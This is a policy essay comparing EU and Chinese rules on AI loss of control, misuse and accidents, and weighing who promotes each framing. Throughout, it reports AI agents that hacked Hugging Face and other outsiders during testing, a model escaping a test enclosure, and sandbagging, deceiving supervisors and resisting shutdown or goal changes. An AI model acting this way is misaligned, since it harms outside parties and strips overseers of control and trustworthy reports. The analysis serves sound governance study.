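### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of how to assess a systemic risk to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. Yoshua Bengio led one of the groups that wrote its chapter on safety and security. Two shorter chapters cover transparency and copyright.

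The Code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the usual meaning. It would cover a model that ignored the stop command one time in twenty, because people could no longer reliably shut it down, even if an engineer could still cut the power. Pistillo (2025), in a report for the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes degrees of loss of control, and the Code seems to include the milder ones.

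Loss of control is one of four risks that companies that sign the Code must always consider. When a signatory develops a new model, it first writes a framework that divides this risk into measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. It then writes scenarios of how control might fail.

The company then tests the model, looking at what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to. These are much like the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report. The tendencies listed include resisting changes to the model's goals, "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for the law. A year after the experts published this list, the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed at least the last two.

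Testers need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Independent testers must take part unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

The company then compares the results with its own criteria, adding a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. The rule also covers development and use, so a company might have to halt work on a model it has never sold.

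Companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, though they must do so in advance, according to Georgetown University's CSET. This stops a company from lowering its standards after a bad result, but the company can still set them low at the start. Another weakness, which matters particularly for loss of control, is that the levels must measure a model's abilities but need not include its tendencies. A company could therefore put two equally able models on the same level even if one deceives its supervisors far more often.

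By the time the company releases the model, it must send the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report includes test results, with at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The company must also describe how it uses the model to develop or oversee other models, which is relevant to the feedback loop that Britain's AI Security Institute warned about in November. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. But it does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and if the office trusts the company, it may accept the full report up to 15 working days late.

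### How the other three risks differ

The other three risks that companies must assess are CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies follow the same steps for all of them, but the details show who the experts thought would cause the harm.

| Risk | What the company must consider | Deadline for the first incident report |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents easier or more destructive | 10 days if someone dies |
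| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | 5 days for a serious breach, 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | 15 days for a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights |
| Loss of control | People being unable to direct, change or shut down a model | 5 days if the model copies itself out or attacks others |

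The first three are mostly misuse, because the experts describe them as things a model enables people to do. Testers therefore have to be at least as good as the likely attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model. That standard is sensible when there is an attacker, but with loss of control, the model may hide what it can do, and the Code can only ask testers to use the best methods available. Järviniemi and colleagues' work on Mythos 5 suggests these methods are not yet very good.

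The security rules cover both kinds of danger. Companies must consider outside attackers with the skill of about ten professionals and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also treat their own models as possible "insider threats", the same category as disloyal employees, because the models might copy themselves out of the company.

The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm, not its cause. If a model resisted shutdown for an hour and hurt nobody, the company would probably have to revise its risk assessment, but no reporting deadline would apply. California is arguably stricter, because developers there must report serious deception by a model even if it has done no damage.

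Ordinary accidents have become a minor theme. "Major accidents" is one of many examples companies should consider when they look for further risks, alongside threats to privacy, the environment and democracy.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The April 2026 version of the European Commission's list had 28 signatories to the whole Code. Many are small firms that are unlikely ever to train a model above the threshold. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki, covers the companies that signed only part of the Code or none of it.

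| Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None, as of January 2026 | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the Code, although their governments had fought binding rules partly on their behalf. Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is going the wrong way on AI. xAI accepted the chapter on loss of control and weapons but not those on copyright and transparency, so it apparently did not object to the rules on extreme risks.

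Companies that refuse the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. For signatories, the European Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow the Code. Chinese developers matter here too, because several of the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

### Enforcement and the gap before release

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) that the office can also have a model taken off the market.

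The first test of these powers came immediately. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that on 31 July Commission officials were already talking to both companies about their agents' break-ins. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint was presumably about timing.

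The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outsiders. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office's questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

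On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The experts also discussed whether people can still monitor models and whether AI might soon improve itself. The only known action so far has been to ask questions, with no known fines or orders.

A fine may be difficult to impose. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a contained test into real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned to attack Hugging Face. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better case, though one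 could argue that a test becomes a real-world one as soon as the agents start attacking a real company.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised more than that under the Code, which commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The AI Office can ask whether they kept that promise, but it probably could not fine them for breaking it if the Act itself does not apply.

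This gap comes from the law's origins in product regulation. Toys and lifts hurt people after they go on sale, so product law applies from that point. An AI agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, if it sells it at all. The exemption causes no problem for most accidents, but it is a serious flaw for loss of control.

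The office is also short of people. Before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The leaders of the Code's safety groups had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. They noted that Britain's institute, which had no regulation to enforce, had recruited experts from the leading companies by paying more and hiring faster.

### The duties that lawmakers postponed

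While the AI Office was gaining powers over frontier models, the Union delayed much of the original law through the AI Omnibus, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025. High-risk duties for tasks such as hiring and lending were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the first date has moved to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

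| Rules | Main danger | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Misuse and loss of control | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Misuse | December 2026 |
| High-risk tasks, such as hiring | Accident, including unfair treatment | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Accident | August 2028 |

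The postponed duties mostly covered accidents. If a program wrongly rejects disabled applicants in 2027, its maker will have had no duty under the Act to check for this before selling it. The delay also slightly affects misuse and loss of control, because it postpones the requirements that high-risk systems resist tampering by outsiders and that the people who oversee them be able to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button" or something similar. The stop button is the Act's plainest shutdown requirement, and it applies to individual systems such as a loan program, which are unlikely to escape anyone's control.

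The delay has practical explanations and doesn't show that officials decided accidents matter less. Conformity assessments rely on detailed technical standards for many kinds of product, and Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines. National regulators were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. By contrast, 13 experts needed only nine months to write a code for a handful of companies. The politics of the systemic-risk rules were probably also easier, since those rules fall mainly on a few large American companies, while high-risk duties fall on thousands of European businesses.

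The Union's revised product liability directive will give accident victims some help sooner. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Makers will be strictly liable when a defective AI system injures someone. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so it will do little for an applicant unfairly rejected by a program.

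## China: from controllable technology to loss of control

China began regulating AI before the European Union did. The EU was initially concerned with faulty products, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, was concerned with what AI might show the public. The CAC's binding rules still deal mostly with content. Loss of control first appeared as an explicit scenario in September 2024, in non-binding guidance. By July 2026, President Xi Jinping was calling for AI to stay under human control. Two Chinese terms recur throughout this history, and translators render both in several ways.

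### "Anquan" and "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials don't have to choose between them. English-speaking officials tend to say "safety" when a machine might fail and "security" when somebody might attack, so a translator who picks one word hints at accident or misuse. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* from a think tank linked to the industry ministry, uses the same word for AI, computer networks and data. Ding translated the word as "Safety/Security" in *ChinAI #343*.

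Other translators have disagreed over the title of a single document, the Chinese standard TC260-003, which sets tests for chatbots. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) gives the title as "Basic Security Requirements", while *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives it as "Basic Safety Requirements". Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute would hardly show in Chinese.

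*Anquan* also covers risks that "safety" and "security" usually don't. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the standards committee that works under the CAC, lists foreign export restrictions among AI's safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also lists threats to "ideological security". An American official would treat export restrictions as trade policy and would call efforts to protect ideological security censorship.

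"Misuse" also has a different meaning in TC260's official English text, which distinguishes "misuse, abuse, and malicious use", so "misuse" must include acts without malice. One of the committee's examples is an employee who types confidential data into a chatbot. The employee intends no harm, and most Western authors would put the case closer to accident.

The word "controllable" does not specify who has control. In industrial policy it is often the state, as in the 2017 development plan, where the word was closely associated with independence from foreign suppliers. In some later documents it is the developer. TC260 also said that users in government and other key sectors should make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control". A ministry that runs a Chinese model on Chinese chips has controllable technology in the industrial-policy sense, even if the engineers who built the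 model cannot predict what it will do.

"Loss of control" is no more settled. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written for CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, the military law scholar Li Qiang (not the premier) reports finding no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. His proposed definition covers AI systems that do not work towards the goals people intended or that people cannot effectively oversee. The first part is broad enough to include a chatbot that misreads a question. Official drafters have used the phrase just as loosely. In the 2024 framework it describes a system that breaks down after improper use or an outside attack. In the 2025 version it also describes terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons, which is plainly misuse.

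Li's more useful suggestion comes from international law, where courts have used two tests to decide when a state controls an armed group abroad. The "effective control" test requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The "overall control" test requires only that the state equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. Li thinks both tests could apply to AI by analogy, which would draw a distinction that the word "control" alone does not. OpenAI had launched and equipped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it arguably had overall control, but it did not have effective control because nobody ordered the attack.

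In February 2025, Chinese and American experts met in Munich for a dialogue run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. They proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

### Binding rules: content first

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from producing content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

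AIR 2024 describes China's system as government licensing, while Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as registration. It is formally a registration system, but companies have generally waited for the regulator's clearance before opening a chatbot to the public, so it works much like a licence. Neither the United States nor Britain has a requirement this strict.

The regulator mostly looks at text. TC260-003 lists 31 risks, such as promoting ethnic hatred, that companies must reduce in their training data and in their models' answers. In 2024 the committee included the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a draft, then removed it from a later one. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

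American evaluators, by contrast, have usually assessed how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could find on the internet. The two approaches can give different results for the same model. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents passes a content test, but that test doesn't show what the model knows or what it would tell someone who got round its refusals.

The 2023 measures do not apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not have covered a test like OpenAI's, which involved no public service. The European Union's law has a similar gap.

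One other binding text, a set of trial rules on research ethics also from 2023, comes closer to addressing control. It requires developers to undergo an additional review before they build highly autonomous decision systems for settings that are dangerous or could harm people's health. The requirement also covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

### Human control as a diplomatic phrase

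Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. CAICT's 2024 report on managing AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告*, quotes the initiative's call to keep improving the "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" of AI. The initiative also states that AI should always remain under human control, a sentence Chinese diplomats have repeated ever since, and gives this task to the organisations that do the research and development. It objects to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI. The initiative is a proposal to other governments and places no obligations on companies.

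In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior leaders of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", the same three adjectives as in the 2017 plan. Study sessions don't make law, but they show officials what to work on. Much of this one concerned self-reliance in chips and basic software, so "controllable" could refer either to China's control over its own technology or to keeping AI systems under control.

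China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, describes the plan's safety proposals as detailed but its implementation as unclear. China also proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but gave few details and no firm timetable.

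### The Safety Governance Framework, 1.0 and 2.0

The most informative Chinese text on loss of control is a technical one, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 released the first version in September 2024. It released the second a year later with China's national computer emergency response centre, under the CAC's guidance. The CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" in its announcement, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates. According to the same article, the regulator has not rushed to write new binding law since the generative AI rules, and has kept its influence through these updates instead.

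In version 1.0 the committee sorted risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology, for example models that nobody can explain, biased data or invented facts. "Application" risks come from its use, and include cyberattacks, crime, weapons and what the committee calls cognitive warfare. These groups don't quite match the Western categories of accident and misuse, because the committee sorted by where a problem arises rather than whether anybody intended it. Data theft and deliberate attacks on a model count as inherent risks because they exploit its weaknesses. A self-driving car crash caused by a model's mistake counts as an application risk because it happens on the road.

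Loss of control came last among the application risks, as the third of three "ethical" ones, after an entry on changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. The committee wrote that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Its countermeasure was emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors, which would be better suited to a faulty program in a power station than to an AI trying to seize control.

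SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies a third group of risks as the main structural change. These "derivative" risks are AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies, and they resemble what the International AI Safety Report calls systemic risk. The drafters also gave loss of control much more space.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
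|---|---|---|
| Risk groups | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Loss of control as a scenario | Last of the "ethical" risks | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then self-copying and a search for power |
| Loss of control as a principle | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Remedies for it | Emergency measures in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", regular tests by developers |
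| Weapons | Misuse of dual-use technology | "Loss of control" over weapons knowledge |
| Grading | Register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | Five risk levels, based on intelligence, use and scale |

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to version 2.0's new appendix on trustworthy AI. It begins with the principle of human control, under which people should make the final decision at critical stages and there should be a way to cut a system off in "extreme situations". They also consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of models that anyone can download. The drafters warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

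These two concerns conflict, because nobody in Beijing could switch off a downloaded copy running in Brazil. For open models, the drafters proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from them, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

In both versions of the scenario, AI becomes self-aware and then competes with people for control. The usual account of loss of control doesn't require self-awareness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed skill, a goal and an internet connection, and whether they were aware of anything made no difference to the company. Tying the danger to self-awareness makes it sound further off than it may be.

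### What 2026 added

A state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The White House council had reasoned similarly in 2016. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

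Official attention then moved to agents. TC260 put agent safety on its list of priorities in April, and in May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for agents, described in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under these, developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, stepping in, blocking it and recovering afterwards. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Operational loss of control is a more practical idea than the awakening machine, and it describes the failures of that summer fairly well. However, the guidelines leave a good deal of the oversight to users, who may not notice what an agent is doing.

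Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to watch both its intrinsic and derivative risks. These are two of the three groups in framework 2.0, so the Party's leader was using the committee's terms within a year. TC260 published version 3.0 in September, shortly before Xi visited the White House, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in a briefing of 23 September.

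The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, emphasized other dangers in an essay that month. He listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). He also named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. This warning concerns misuse, with the United States as the likely culprit.

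The commerce ministry's draft export controls of 16 October took a similar approach. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that they list 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) added that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

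The draft leaves a large gap in protection against misuse because it exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI concluded that it would not end the release of open models. Criminals abroad could therefore keep downloading them. The controls would have more effect on which foreign companies and governments get technology that China has not published, so they make AI controllable mainly in the sense that the state controls it. Two years earlier, TC260 had counted other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk.

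| Document | Legal force | Main danger | Who should be in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Harmful and politically sensitive content | The company, over its service's output |
| Research ethics rules, 2023 | Binding | Harm to people, influence on public opinion | Reviewers, before development |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Proposal to other governments | Misuse, loss of control, exclusion from technology | Developers |
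| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance | Nearly all of them | Developers, operators and users |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Proposal to other governments | Several | Mostly governments, in cooperation |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | Accident, loss of control | Users, with developers able to step in |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Draft, would bind exporters | Misuse | The state |

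### Two comparisons of the documents

Researchers have tried to measure how much Chinese and Western governments' concerns about AI overlap. For AIR 2024, a team mostly from American universities collected eight government policies (five Chinese, two European and Biden's executive order) and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line themselves, without using language models to summarise, and noted each risk named in the texts. They then grouped the results from the bottom up into 314 specific risks, 45 broader categories, 16 groups and four main headings.

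The paper reports that the EU, the United States and China share seven of the 45 categories, although its text names ten. These include automated decisions, discrimination, privacy violations, misrepresentation, advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Most of them involve accidents or unfair treatment by a company. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in Chinese rules, and only the generative AI measures named damage to a person's dignity, honour and reputation. Only the American order described harm to workers' rights and job quality.

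The team also compared the generative AI measures with the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Each company's policies covered more than 90% of the categories in the measures. Only two categories were missing from both, the unsafe operation of autonomous systems and advice in regulated fields, and an unreliable model can do damage in either. The companies' terms state that users bear the risks, including the risk of wrong answers.

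This kind of count records whether a government mentions a risk, not how much it cares about the risk or what it does about it, so a passing reference to autonomous systems counts as much as a detailed set of rules on political content. Still, the shared categories suggest that talks could start with reliability and privacy, which is roughly where Siddiqui and colleagues looked next.

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages by type of risk and type of remedy, using a scheme adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences through discussion. The team did not calculate a formal measure of how often the coders agreed.

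| Subject | Agreement on the risk | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to users | Strong | Both want people to know what system they are dealing with |
| Reliability | Strong | Both want systems that work as required |
| Weapons and hacking abilities | Moderate | Both mention them, but Chinese testers treat chemicals as forbidden content |
| Bias, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity | Moderate | Similar words, different emphases |
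| Privacy | Weak | Different understandings |

Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about loss of control, including AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades oversight, but "undeniably" much more discussion of it in American documents. They left out international declarations to see what each government told its own people. The phrase about human control was common in Chinese diplomacy in 2024 but rare in domestic documents.

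That finding is now out of date. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which has since been revoked, and TC260 published its first framework three months after the researchers finished. By the autumn of 2026, the White House's official benchmark measured hacking ability, while Chinese guidance named loss of control as a principle. A new comparison of the two governments' documents might well find the imbalance reversed.

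### Who argues for it in China

The idea came into Chinese policy largely through scientists with international standing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". One of its lead authors was Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two other Tsinghua professors also signed it: Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, who leads the university's institute on the international governance of AI. Chinese and Western scientists also meet regularly in private at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying itself and deceiving regulators.

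Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has more direct influence. He chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs come from the computer emergency centre, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that his colleague Wang Yingchun, in a commentary for the CAC's website, called the shift from preventing particular risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing who also wrote a commentary on framework 2.0, described the new principle as a guard against dangers to human survival.

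Concordia AI supplies evidence and contacts. Its founder, Brian Tse, said at the 2026 conference in Shanghai that experts had become more worried about cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, Sixth Tone reported. In May the organisation found in its tests of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Senior officials have mostly used terms other than "loss of control". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained competition over AI, which is a structural risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the speech and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was founded in Paris a few weeks later as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Ding's warning suited a government facing American chip controls, but it may also have been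 right.

### Concern or positioning?

Some of the official language is meant for foreigners. TC260 wrote that it had prepared version 1.0 to implement Xi's global initiative, and it published both versions with official English translations. Specialists at DigiChina's *Forum* discussed Xi's 2026 speech as part of Beijing's offer of an alternative model for AI development, and Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described it as diplomacy to challenge American dominance. The contrast with Washington helps China, and Euronews drew that contrast on the day of the Shenzhen summit in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

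Chinese officials have also rejected every suggestion of slowing down. When Anthropic's leaders called for a slower pace in September, a state newspaper dismissed this as a "Cold War" tactic. Refusing to slow down is weak evidence that leaders in either country don't sincerely fear losing control. Chinese leaders could fear it and still suspect that a pause would freeze America's lead, just as several American senators fear a pause that China would ignore.

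The argument that China's concern is sincere rests on its domestic actions. Sheehan and Singer note that officials launched framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week and presented a different initiative at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use, though they add that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

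This is good evidence that the framework matters at home, but weaker evidence that its part on loss of control does, because the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer describe concern labels on AI-generated content, the Party's oldest worry about AI. The agent guidelines are better evidence for that part, and so is the Party's motive. The Party intends to supervise everything in the country, so it has its own reason to dislike a system that nobody controls, and Sheehan and Singer list AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control" among its fears.

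CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That belief, which is untested, would explain why they can warn about loss of control and keep building AI. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed the test enclosure of Britain's AI Security Institute, much as American models had escaped theirs.

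Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting the same month that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. If that law required developers to test for loss of control before release, it would be stronger evidence of concern than any speech, because Chinese companies would have to pay for the testing.

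## Who promotes each label, and their reasons

Most groups that promote a label would benefit if governments adopted it. An intelligence agency that warns about hackers may get a larger budget, and a nonprofit that tests models for deception may get more work. That doesn't make either of them wrong. Motives matter most when a group asks officials to accept a claim they cannot check.

### Misuse

Security agencies, many defence analysts and some AI companies put misuse first. They argue that the case for doing so requires no theory about how machines might behave, because criminals, terrorists and hostile states already try to do harm, and better tools make that harm more likely. They also argue that officials can act on what they measure. If a model finds a flaw in a water utility's software, somebody can repair it that week, but there is no similar repair for a model that might deceive its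 supervisors in three years' time.

People who study loss of control accept part of this. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that risks with simpler causal chains tend to look better supported by evidence, even when other dangers are just as serious.

Security agencies gain authority from the misuse label because preventing misuse depends on secrets that only they hold. The label also suits companies, because it makes them the government's partners in keeping models away from terrorists rather than defendants when their products injure customers.

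Critics reply that focusing on attackers leaves the developer's own conduct unexamined. No criminal directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example. Limits on access also stop working once anyone can download a model of similar ability, after which better defence is the only protection against misuse.

### Accident

Standards bodies, consumer and civil-rights groups and product-liability lawyers start from people AI has already harmed, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. They point out that societies have long experience with faulty products. Inspectors check products, courts make manufacturers pay for harm, and manufacturers then take more care. Applying this approach to AI doesn't require predicting how capable it will become.

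Many in this group think enforcement is missing. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection from the deadlier problem that America's public-interest regulators no longer work.

Engineers who write standards and auditors who check compliance would get more business from this approach, and lawyers would earn fees. Campaign groups would get rules they could enforce in court.

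The weakness of product law is that it develops in response to damage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries built up their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. That method fails if the first accident is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can recall. Product law can also be slow, and Europe has already postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

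### Loss of control

The best-known advocates of the loss-of-control label are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. The AI-testing organisations METR and Apollo Research also stress it, as do some leaders and staff of the largest AI companies.

They argue that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and stops people from changing the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent trained by reward to keep many options open, which it can't do once it is switched off.

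During training, developers reward behaviour that looks good to them. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model which understood this could behave well until its developers trusted it. The philosopher Leonard Dung expects competition to lead somebody to build such systems even if most developers would rather wait. Since loss of control might be irreversible, advocates think governments cannot wait for proof.

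The weakest step in the argument is applying Turner's proof, which is about optimal agents, to today's models, which are far from optimal. Summerfield and colleagues, whom Uuk and colleagues also cite, compare research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, and warn researchers against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that may have a simpler explanation.

Advocates of this label have interests too. Marius Hobbhahn asked Congress to require independent evaluators inside AI companies, which is work his own organisation, Apollo Research, does. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power to investors. But not every advocate has a commercial interest. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that the speakers due on 16 September were Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder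 of the Future of Life Institute. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list.

### People who reject the three labels

A fourth group thinks the three categories leave out the most important harms, which can occur without malicious use, a malfunction or a loss of control. A hiring program can do exactly what its buyer wants and still shut out older applicants. Reliable software can put thousands of people out of work, and a few companies can come to own a technology that everyone else depends on.

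Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to letting private companies shape the human future, whether or not AI could cause extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do in the global South. It gives the example of Kenya, which had disinformation campaigns before chatbots existed. A co-author has argued elsewhere that rich countries' fear of extinction draws investment into a digital economy that poorer countries pay for.

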